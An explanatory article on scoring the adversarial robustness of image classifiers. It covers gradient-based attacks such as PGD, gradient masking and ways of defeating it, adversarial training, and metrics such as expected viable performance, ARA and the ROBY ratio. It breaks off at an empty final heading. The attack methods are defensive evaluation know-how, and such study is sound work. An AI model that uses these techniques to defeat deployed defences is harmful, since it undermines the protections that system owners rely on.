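# Measuring adversarial robustness by a system's intended outcomes

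## Adversarial inputs and the usual ways of scoring robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep doing its task when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. In 2004 spammers were already getting messages past learned filters by adding words typical of legitimate email. About ten years later, researchers found that neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, misclassified photographs after changes too small for a person to see. Since then engineers have mostly measured robustness by attacking a model with alterations up to a fixed size and reporting the share of inputs it still gets right. The alternative is to start from the system's purpose and measure how much useful work it still does under attack, or how much harm its errors do and what resources the attacker needs to cause them.

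### What an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered or composed to make a machine learning system fail. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, had labelled correctly. The pattern changed no value in the image by more than 0.007 on the network's scale, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The picture looked the same to the eye, but the network's label changed from "panda" with 58% confidence to "gibbon" with 99% (rounded figures from University of Toronto lecture slides).

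Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect by the large number of values in an image. A neural network works largely by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose an attacker changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, the sum grows by ε × m × n. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01 the sum rises by about 10.5, although each product changes by only 0.00007 on average. Random noise of the same strength has little effect because the changes it makes to the sum mostly cancel out.

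### The threat model

No classifier withstands every possible change, since an attacker who can replace the whole image can always get a different label. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

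*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants any wrong label, from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In some applications, one kind of mistake matters much more than others. For example, the maker of a virus scanner worries more about malicious programs labeled harmless than about harmless programs labeled malicious.

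Testers usually assume a white-box attacker, who can see the model's weights and any defence around it, rather than a black-box attacker, who sees at most the outputs. This assumption is reasonable, even if it seems pessimistic, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks. White-box access also permits the strongest attacks and so, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), gives the most accurate measurement of robustness.

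What the attacker can do is normally expressed as a limit on perturbation size, meaning how far the altered input lies from the original by a stated distance. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, describe the common distances in plain terms. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. (A third, L0, counts how many values changed at all.)

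The choice between L-infinity and L2 distance affects which changes a test allows. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every value by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, the L-infinity distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance is about 1.74. If the attacker instead changes only one value, by 0.5, both distances are 0.5. A limit of 8/255 on L-infinity distance allows only the first change, and a limit of 0.5 on L2 distance allows only the second.

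Neither limit reflects how someone would alter a road sign with a sticker. Carlini and his co-authors concede that these threat models are highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a model which fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. Failing a bounded test can therefore be a good reason to reject a model, but passing is weak evidence that the model is safe to use, because a model that withstands small bounded changes may still fail under realistic ones.

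### How an attacker searches

Random testing rarely finds such inputs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker instead searches for failures deliberately, using a method adapted from training. To train a network, engineers compute a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and then a gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each weight. They use the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the input values, and adjusts those values to raise the loss.

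Goodfellow's panda needed a single such step, with every value shifted by the full ε. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. Π is a correction after each step that brings the image back within the permitted limit. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the correction moves a pixel value that is 9/255 above its original back to 8/255 above it. The attacker often starts from a random point within the limit and may restart several times. An attacker without access to the gradient can try random changes and keep the ones that move the output in the desired direction, but this takes many more queries to the model.

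### The standard scores

**Robust accuracy** is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given maximum size. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly before any attack, and an attack limited to 8/255 makes it mislabel 45 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 45%. Testers who run several attacks count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks scored this way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 98 models built to resist attack. The most robust of them reaches 75.28%, compared with 93.6% on unaltered images.

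A robustness score depends on which samples are counted. In the HEART library, a software package for such tests, "robust" performance is measured on all the samples, and "adversarial" performance only on those the model got right before the attack. The model above has a robust score of 45% and an adversarial score of 50%.

**Attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim within a fixed budget, such as a maximum perturbation size or number of queries. Suppose an attacker makes 90 attempts to cause any error in a model (an untargeted attack) and 45 succeed, a rate of 50%. If the attacker instead needs one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) and gets it in 9 of 90 attempts, the rate against the same model is 10%. A low success rate for one aim is therefore poor evidence about the rate for another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated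 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reported targeted success rates on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because its categories are so similar that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be meaningful. They add that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against.

**Average smallest perturbation** is the distance to the nearest input that changes the output, averaged over the test set. Suppose these distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.4 for five correctly labelled images. The mean is 0.8, though the median is only 0.4. The same distances also give the robust accuracy at every perturbation size. It is 40% at 0.5, because two of the five distances are larger than that, and 20% at 1.0. A second model whose distances are all 0.8 has the same mean, even though its robust accuracy is 100% at 0.5 and zero at 1.0.

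**Certified accuracy** at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no change up to size r can alter the classification. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and the proof covers changes up to at least size 0.5 for 50 of those 90, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%.

One way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing. The tester feeds the model many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and takes the most frequent answer. In the form that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives, the certified L2 radius is

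$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the frequencies of the top two answers, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and answers split 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Because the tester estimates the frequencies from a sample, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calls the resulting score "approximate". *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and the cost at thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image.

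*LipNeXt* favours an alternative that needs no sampling, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change. If no category's score can change by more than 1 per unit of distance, a lead of 1.0 over the runner-up guarantees the label up to distance 0.5, because the top score can fall by at most 0.5 and the runner-up's can rise by at most 0.5.

### Why a score obtained by attack is an upper bound

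A certified radius is a lower bound on the smallest damaging perturbation, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If the attacker finds a damaging change of size 0.6, the smallest one is 0.6 or less, and a better search might find one of size 0.3. Accuracy measured under attack is likewise an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more images to be misclassified. Exact calculation is usually infeasible because the tester would have to examine every permitted change to every image.

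When a model has both bounds under the same threat model, its true robust accuracy lies between them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% at the chosen perturbation size. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the uncertainty is less than one percentage point. Few models have a proof that tight, and for the rest nobody knows how far the measured accuracy exceeds the true one.

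The strength of the attack alone can move a score a long way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network at one size, 8/255, with increasing persistence:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Published defences have often scored well because they were tested against weak attacks. The attacks are often weak because of gradient masking, in which part of the defence, such as a random transformation of the input or a step with no usable gradient, prevents gradients from guiding the attacker's search towards damaging inputs that still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven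 completely and the other partially by averaging gradients over the randomness and replacing the steps that lacked usable gradients with smooth approximations.

Two years later Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. Some of the causes were simple. For example, when a network is extremely confident, the usual loss is so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero and the attack stalls. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any decision.

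Weak attacks have continued to make systems look more robust than they are. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their report had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the threat model permits, and measured accuracy is an upper bound on robustness only if the attacker keeps to the limit. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a new attack limited to changing 50 pixels succeeded on six example images on which two established attacks had failed every time. Six examples do not give a failure rate, but a tester who used only the older attacks would have counted all six as robust.

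Some signs of a weak attack are easy to check. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion when a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, or when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should succeed every time, and if it does not, the search is faulty. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took his models, lists the best known robust accuracy for each model and uses AutoAttack to complement attacks that researchers tailor to a particular defence.

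### Adversarial training

The models that held up best in Croce and Hein's tests were variants of one method. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs made during training, so that it resists similar ones later. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker takes an image x with correct label y and looks for the change δ, within the permitted set S, that makes the loss as high as possible. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights θ to keep the average loss low under these changes. Ordinary training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

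In a single training step on CIFAR-10, the trainer draws a small batch of labelled images and moves each to a random point within 8/255 of the original. It then takes seven PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the current network's loss on these images. Keeping the altered images fixed and their correct labels unchanged, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The attack on the next batch uses the updated network.

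Seven steps only approximate the inner maximum, so the training is limited by the quality of the attack. Mądry and his co-authors found that networks trained on one-step attacks with large perturbations learned to handle the narrow set of inputs those attacks produce but had no resistance to PGD. Training with a strong attack raises robust accuracy, though it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat.

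### What a robust accuracy of 45% leaves open

Suppose a tester correctly measures a robust accuracy of 45% at 8/255 for a machine that sorts mail by reading handwriting. The buyer needs to know whether the machine will still save money. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a sorter whose mistakes cost more than the labour it saves once its error rate passes 5%. That sorter would be useless at both 45% and 75% accuracy, so a thirty-point improvement would not help its owner. The buyer also cannot tell from the score how large a perturbation must be to push accuracy below 95%. One sorter with this score might stay above 95% up to 4/255, while another might drop below it at 1/255. Expected viable performance, the metric McCoppin and colleagues propose, credits a model only for the perturbation sizes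 at which it remains worth using.

Single images are also the wrong unit for scoring a car, because a car approaching a stop sign takes many images of it and may have a map or other sensors. A car with a 45% score on single images might nearly always stop or often drive through, depending on how the rest of the vehicle combines these inputs. For an AI assistant, perturbation size loses most of its meaning, because an attacker can write an entirely new message instead of making small changes to an old one. A successful attack might produce a rude sentence or empty a bank account, and an error count records either as one failure.

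## Expected viable performance

Expected viable performance (EVP) is the area under the curve of a model's performance against perturbation size, counted only up to the point where the model is no longer good enough to use. McCoppin and colleagues developed it at the US Air Force Research Laboratory for people deciding whether a classifier suits a particular job. They derive it from a definition of robustness that applies to engines and animals as well as software.

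### Robustness as expected functionality

Gluck, McNamara and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness in a Variable Environment*, define robustness as how well a system maintains its function when something disturbs it. On this view, robustness is a matter of degree and depends on the kind of disturbance. Their example is a car engine, whose performance drops in very cold and very hot weather. An engineer can plot performance against temperature and summarize the curve by its mean or the area under it. The original air-cooled Volkswagen engine started more reliably in the cold than its water-cooled competitors, so it was more robust to temperature in that respect.

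Walsh, Einstein and Gluck (2013), in *A Quantification of Robustness*, turned this idea into a formula. They were cognitive scientists who found that their field used the word "robustness" loosely, and they tried out the formula on simple rules of thumb for making decisions. In the notation of McCoppin and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

$$R = \mathbb{E}[f(\varepsilon)] = \int f(\varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

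Here f(ε) is the system's functionality, or how well it does its job, under a perturbation of size ε, and p(ε) is the probability of a perturbation of that size. Robustness R is therefore average functionality, with common perturbations weighted more heavily than rare ones. Before applying the formula, the user has to decide what counts as functioning, based on what the system is for.

Two invented image classifiers show how the formula works. Model A resembles an ordinarily trained network, and model B resembles an adversarially trained one. The percentages are their accuracy under attack at five perturbation sizes, measured by L2 distance.

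| Perturbation size | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Model B | 90% | 82% | 72% | 58% | 45% |

If functionality is measured as accuracy and only sizes 0 and 0.5 occur, A's expected functionality is 60% and B's is 81% when attackers alter half of all inputs. When they alter one input in twenty, A's is 91.5% and B's is 89.1%. Gluck and colleagues describe the same reversal for an imaginary animal searching for food. One fixed strategy is excellent in one environment but disastrous after a small change, while another is mediocre but steady. They conclude that nobody can say which strategy is better without knowing how often each environment occurs.

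### Deriving the metric

McCoppin and colleagues add a viability threshold to this formula. The owner of their mail sorter would switch the machine off once its error rate passed 5%. Beyond that point it makes no difference whether the sorter reads 94% of addresses correctly or 45%, so functionality should be zero in both cases. With a(ε) for performance at size ε and τ for the threshold, the definition is

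$$f_\tau(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} a(\varepsilon) & \text{if } a(\varepsilon) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } a(\varepsilon) < \tau \end{cases}$$

For the sorter τ is 95%, and in general it should come from the costs and benefits of the particular application. Putting this definition into the formula for expected functionality gives

$$R_\tau = \int a(\varepsilon)\, \mathbb{I}\big(a(\varepsilon) \ge \tau\big)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

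where the symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

The tester still needs the probabilities p(ε), and usually has no data on how often attackers will use each size. For a reference value, McCoppin and colleagues treat all sizes from 0 up to some maximum M as equally likely. M must be large enough that no model in the comparison is still viable beyond it. The probability density is then 1/M everywhere:

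$$R_\tau = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M a(\varepsilon)\, \mathbb{I}\big(a(\varepsilon) \ge \tau\big)\, d\varepsilon$$

Raising M beyond this point adds only sizes at which every model's functionality is zero. Doubling M halves every model's score and leaves the ratios between models unchanged. The factor 1/M therefore carries no information for a comparison, and they drop it. They also end the integral at D, the smallest size at which performance falls below the threshold. The result is EVP:

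$$\mathrm{EVP} = \int_0^{D} a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon, \qquad D = \inf\{\varepsilon : a(\varepsilon) < \tau\}$$

Without the factor 1/M, EVP is not strictly an average. If performance is a fraction between 0 and 1, EVP is a distance in the same units as the perturbation size. An EVP for L2 attacks therefore cannot be compared with one for L-infinity attacks, and readers cannot tell from the number alone whether it is high.

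Accuracy within the viable range lies between τ and 100%, so EVP lies between τ × D and D, where D is the largest perturbation the system can take. Suppose again that two mail sorters both have a robust accuracy of 45% at 8/255, but one stays above 95% up to 4/255 and the other only up to 1/255. With τ = 95%, the first sorter's EVP is between 3.8 and 4 in units of 1/255, and the second's is between 0.95 and 1. Their EVPs therefore differ about fourfold, even though their robust accuracy at 8/255 is the same. At a threshold this strict, EVP nearly equals D, and the height of the accuracy curve matters much only when the threshold is lower.

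Ending the integral at D assumes that a model that has dropped below the threshold does not recover at larger sizes. This always holds for true accuracy under attack, because an attacker with a larger limit can still choose a smaller change. The assumption can fail for natural disturbances, which McCoppin and colleagues also want the metric to cover. For example, a digit reader might misread an 8 turned by 90 degrees but read it correctly again at 180. The integral up to M would then include both usable ranges, while EVP would include only the one nearest zero.

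At an error rate of exactly 5%, the mail sorter saves nothing, because its mistakes cost as much as the labour it replaces, yet its functionality under EVP is still 0.95. McCoppin and colleagues note that other performance measures can replace accuracy in the formula, such as precision (the share of positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). The sorter's owner could use net savings, which would fall smoothly to zero at the threshold instead of dropping abruptly from 0.95.

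### Models A and B at two thresholds

For a task that needs 70% accuracy, the calculation for model A starts with the point where its curve crosses 70%. Between sizes 0 and 0.25 its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. If the curve is a straight line between these measurements, it reaches 70% at 0.25 × 25/35, or about 0.179. The average accuracy up to that point is 82.5%, so

$$\mathrm{EVP}_A = 0.825 \times 0.179 \approx 0.15$$

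Model B stays above 70% at size 0.5 and falls from 72% to 58% by 0.75, so it crosses the threshold at about 0.536. Its viable area has three pieces:

$$\mathrm{EVP}_B = 0.86 \times 0.25 + 0.77 \times 0.25 + 0.71 \times 0.036 \approx 0.43$$

B's score is nearly three times A's. But B scores zero for a task that needs 92%, because it reaches only 90% even on unaltered images. A stays above 92% up to a size of about 0.021 and has an EVP of about 0.02. The ranking changes at a threshold of about 88.5%.

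Robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.5 would favour B for both tasks, by 72% to 25%. A buyer who needed 92% accuracy and chose on that basis would get a model that never reaches it. EVP prevents this mistake, but the buyer also has to check how high the winning score is. A tolerates almost no perturbation before its accuracy falls below 92%, so neither model is suitable if attacks are likely.

### Calculating EVP from measurements

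In practice a tester knows accuracy only at the sizes tested. McCoppin and colleagues approximate the area with the trapezoid rule. The tester measures accuracy at a rising series of sizes, replaces every value below the threshold with zero, and adds up the areas under the straight lines that join neighbouring points:

$$\mathrm{EVP} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(\varepsilon_i) + f(\varepsilon_{i-1})}{2}\,(\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_{i-1})$$

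With the five measurements in the table above and a threshold of 70%, only the value at size 0 counts for A, and the sum is (0.95 + 0)/2 × 0.25, or about 0.12. For B, the first three values count, and the sum is 0.215 + 0.193 + 0.09, or about 0.50. The correct figures were 0.15 for A and 0.43 for B, so the coarse sum is about 19% too low for A and 15% too high for B.

The errors come from the interval in which the curve crosses the threshold. The sum joins the last viable point to zero at the next point, which adds half an interval's worth of area regardless of where the crossing lies. This adds too much for B, which crosses the threshold 0.036 after its last viable point, less than half an interval (0.125), and too little for A, which crosses 0.179 after its own. The error is worse at the 92% threshold, where A's coarse sum is still 0.12, about six times the correct value, because the same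 single measurement is viable at any threshold above 60% and up to 95%.

Smaller intervals reduce the error. With straight lines between the original five points and a threshold of 70%, the sum behaves as follows:

| Interval between tested sizes | EVP of A | EVP of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.443 |
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.432 |
| Exact area | 0.147 | 0.433 |

McCoppin and colleagues found that the score for ResNet50, a common image network, stabilized on CIFAR-10 once the sampling interval was below 0.2 in L2 distance. They recommend an interval of 0.1 or less, with finer sampling wherever the curve has visible bumps. The attack's steps must be smaller than the interval, and they used steps of 0.005.

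An interval of 0.1 may still be too coarse for a fragile model. With an interval of 0.01, the paper reports an EVP of 6.5 for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. This figure must be based on accuracy in percent, because such a network does not withstand perturbations of size 6.5. It corresponds to 0.065 in the units used for A and B. With any threshold of 50% or more, the network's viable range is between 0.065 and 0.13 wide, or about one recommended interval. A tester who cannot sample more finely can estimate the crossing point by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side of it. For A and B this gives 0.15 and 0.43 from only five measurements each, though it relies on the curve being nearly straight between those two measurements.

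Measuring accuracy at each additional perturbation size means attacking the whole test set again. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, obtained the entire curve of accuracy against perturbation size from one search per image. They drew random images until the model had classified 1,000 correctly, and for each of these they ran 450 search steps to find the smallest perturbation that changed the answer. They recorded the size of that perturbation, and recorded zero for each image the model had misclassified from the start. The accuracy at any size is the share of recorded values that exceed it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also recommends building the curve from attacks that look for the smallest damaging change, and warns that these attacks only estimate its size.

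The tester can compute EVP from such a list of distances by reducing every distance larger than D to D and taking the average. Without this cap, the result is the average smallest perturbation, which equals the area under the whole performance curve. For the earlier five images, with distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.4, suppose the threshold is now 60%. Accuracy is 100% up to 0.2, 80% up to 0.4, and 40% just beyond, so D is 0.4. The capped distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and EVP is their mean, 0.36. The model whose distances are all 0.8 has the same average smallest perturbation but an EVP of 0.8, because one unusually resistant image raises the first model's average but has little effect on its EVP.

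Like measured robust accuracy, a measured EVP is an upper bound. Moderate errors in accuracy can produce larger errors in EVP, because a stronger attack both lowers the curve and moves the crossing point towards zero. If a stronger attack lowered B's accuracy by another five percentage points at every size above zero, B's EVP at the 70% threshold would fall from 0.43 to 0.34, a loss of more than a fifth. Chance has a smaller but not negligible effect. With 1,000 test images, accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is enough to shift B's EVP by about 0.02.

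### The experiments with ResNet50

McCoppin and colleagues tested the metric on ready-made ResNet50 networks from a public software library. Some had been trained normally and others adversarially, against perturbations of a given L2 size. On ImageNet, the normally trained network's accuracy fell steeply as perturbations grew. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell gradually, and its EVP was larger at a threshold of 50%.

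On CIFAR-10 they compared an ordinary network with three adversarially trained ones and varied the threshold. A different network came out best in each range:

| Viability threshold | Training with the highest EVP |
|---|---|
| Above about 95% | Ordinary training |
| Between 85% and 95% | Adversarial training at size 0.25 |
| Below 85% | Adversarial training at successively larger sizes as the threshold falls |

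The pattern arises because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A strict threshold favours a network that starts out very accurate, while a lenient one favours a network whose accuracy declines slowly. The ordinary network may win above 95% only because, like A at 92%, it is the only one that reaches the threshold, even if it tolerates almost no perturbation.

In another comparison, the threshold was 70%, and training against perturbations of size 0.5 gave a higher EVP than training against larger ones. Suppose retraining model B against larger perturbations raised its accuracy at size 1 from 45% to 60% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 90% to 85%. The gain would add nothing to EVP because both accuracies at size 1 are below 70%, while the loss would count in full because both accuracies on unaltered images are above it. More adversarial training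 can therefore lower EVP, which matters for any rule that would require such training.

The measurements behind this comparison were 0.25 apart, wider than the interval McCoppin and colleagues themselves recommend. At that spacing, the trapezoid sum can be wrong by roughly 0.09 in either direction near a 70% threshold, so a small difference between networks could be an artefact of the sampling. Their explanation is sound in principle because it follows from the definition of EVP and the known drawback of adversarial training, but the exact training size at which EVP peaks is less certain.

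### The accuracy-robustness area

McCoppin and colleagues consider the accuracy-robustness area (ARA) the closest existing metric to theirs. Woods and colleagues define it as the area between a model's performance curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% for ten equally common categories. They measure perturbation size as the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. On this scale, 0 means no change and 1 means turning an all-black image white, whatever the image's resolution. The area extends to the perturbation size S at which the model does no better than the naive classifier, so the tester does not have to choose a maximum size.

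When the curve is close to a straight line, the area is close to a triangle. With A for accuracy on unaltered images and N for the naive classifier's accuracy,

$$\mathrm{ARA} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, S\, (A - N)$$

ARA has no viability threshold, and the published results show the effect of leaving one out. Woods and colleagues compared one of their own CIFAR-10 networks with an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. The first three rows of the table give their figures. The last two rows give EVPs estimated from those figures by treating both curves as straight lines.

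| | Network from Mądry's group | Network of Woods and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| Size at which accuracy falls to 10% | about 0.03 | about 0.07 |
| ARA | 0.0124 | 0.0197 |
| EVP, threshold 50% | about 0.011 | about 0.013 |
| EVP, threshold 70% | about 0.006 | 0 |

The network of Woods and colleagues is about 60% more robust by ARA. It also has the higher EVP when the task needs 50% accuracy, but it fails a 70% requirement even without an attacker. ARA gives the same ranking for both tasks, so it is convenient for comparing training methods in general, which is how Woods and colleagues used it, but unsuitable for choosing a model for a particular task.

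Assuming ten categories, ARA is 0.27 for model A and at least 0.60 for model B. B's exact value is unknown because the area extends to the point where accuracy falls to 10%, and B's accuracy is still 45% at size 1. B therefore ranks first on ARA for every purpose, including the one that needs 92% accuracy.

EVP and ARA differ even when the viability threshold equals the naive classifier's accuracy, because ARA measures only the area above that level and EVP measures the area down to zero. For A, measured up to perturbation size 0.72, EVP is 0.34 and ARA is 0.27. The difference is a rectangle 0.10 high and 0.72 wide. Because this rectangle grows with the range of perturbations a model tolerates, EVP puts relatively more weight on that range and ARA puts more on accuracy under small perturbations, as McCoppin and colleagues point out.

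### The ROBY ratio

The robustness measure used by the software tool ROBY already includes a threshold. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2020) proposed the measure in *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* for accidental damage to images, such as blur, noise or poor exposure. The user sets a minimum acceptable accuracy and a range of plausible alterations. Robustness is the share of that range in which the model's accuracy meets the minimum.

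They applied the definition to a network that detects breast cancer in microscope images, and set the minimum accuracy at 80%. The network scored 100% for shifted, rotated and enlarged images, but 17% for changes in brightness and 20% for noise. After they retrained it with altered copies of the training images, the noise score rose to 100% and the brightness score to 61%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *ROBY* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021) extended the definition from images to sounds, text and any other input for which a user can define an alteration.

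For model B with a threshold of 70%, the ratio is 54% if the range runs from 0 to 1, since B is viable up to 0.536. It is 27% if the range runs to 2, and 100% if it stops at 0.5. McCoppin and colleagues object that the ratio depends on a maximum the user has to choose. The objection is weaker for the use Arcaini and colleagues had in mind, since an engineer may know how badly a microscope can overexpose an image. An attacker has no such natural limit, and two laboratories that chose different maxima could not compare their ratios.

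The ratio also does not reflect how accurate the model is within the viable range. A model that holds 99% accuracy up to perturbation size 0.5 and one that holds 71% get the same ratio, but their EVPs are about 0.50 and 0.36. At a 70% threshold, the EVP gap between models with the same viable range can be not much larger than this, because average accuracy in that range must lie between 70% and 100%. If one model tolerates perturbations more than 1/0.7 (about 1.4) times as large as another does, EVP and the ROBY ratio always rank the two in the same order, provided the range for the ratio is long enough to cover both. At a 95% threshold, the metrics can rank two models differently only if the models' tolerances are within roughly 5% of each other.

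A and B differ in tolerance by a factor of three at the 70% threshold, so it is no surprise that the two metrics agree on them:

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at size 0.5 | 25% | 72% |
| ARA, ten categories | 0.27 | at least 0.60 |
| ROBY ratio, threshold 70%, range 0 to 1 | 18% | 54% |
| EVP, threshold 70% | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| ROBY ratio, threshold 92%, range 0 to 1 | 2% | 0% |
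| EVP, threshold 92% | 0.02 | 0 |

Most of the practical difference between these metrics comes from the threshold. EVP would add little for a tester who already reports the ROBY ratio with a fixed maximum, but it could change the decision of one who reports only robust accuracy or ARA.

Measuring the ratio raises the same sampling problem as EVP. *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which ten evenly spaced measurements all lie above the threshold, for a score of 100%, but the curve dips below the threshold between them, so the true score is far lower. The paper's method estimates how far the curve could bend between two neighbouring measurements and adds one at the midpoint only if the curve might cross the threshold. For compressed images of handwritten digits, it gave a score of 4.49% from 17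 measurements in 39 minutes, compared with 4.59% from 1,024 measurements in 2,365 minutes for a dense, even grid. The same approach would suit EVP, since most of the error in its trapezoid sum also comes from the crossing.

### Work since 2023

McCoppin and colleagues presented EVP in 2023 at ICMLA, a conference on applications of machine learning. No later publication appears to use, extend or test it. Other researchers have continued to move from measuring robustness at a single perturbation size to measuring it over the whole curve, but they define their metrics without a viability threshold.

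The metric closest in form to expected viable performance is "expected robustness" in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), which is average accuracy when perturbation sizes up to a maximum are equally likely. For sizes from 0 to 1, it is about 35% for model A and 70% for model B, regardless of the models' intended use. But it did distinguish between models with equivalent robust accuracy at the maximum size, and was higher for those trained with a planned schedule of perturbation sizes.

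*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) also averages accuracy over perturbation sizes from 0.05 to 0.35 in L-infinity distance, and states that the idea is not new. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) replaces accuracy with the model's confidence on the worst input found at each size.

*ARB4WM* (2026) comes closer to measuring useful work. It tests world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, on simulated control tasks. For one of its two groups of tasks, the curve shows the share of tasks that the system completes at each attack size. A viability threshold would be easy to add. If a robot arm must succeed at least 90% of the time, its owner could count the area under the curve only up to the attack size at which success drops below 90%.

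McCoppin and colleagues planned to develop methods for finding the right threshold, as well as "soft" thresholds, where functionality would decline gradually instead of dropping to zero. A soft threshold would reduce the effect of small measurement errors near the cut-off. At present, a model measured at 69.9% counts as useless and one measured at 70.1% as viable, although a test on 1,000 images is too small to distinguish them. Neither the methods nor the soft thresholds appear to have been published. The experimental evidence for EVP still consists of the tests of ResNet50 networks on two collections of photographs. Nobody appears to have checked whether models with a higher EVP are more useful to their owners under real attacks.

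## Choosing the threshold and the attacks to average over

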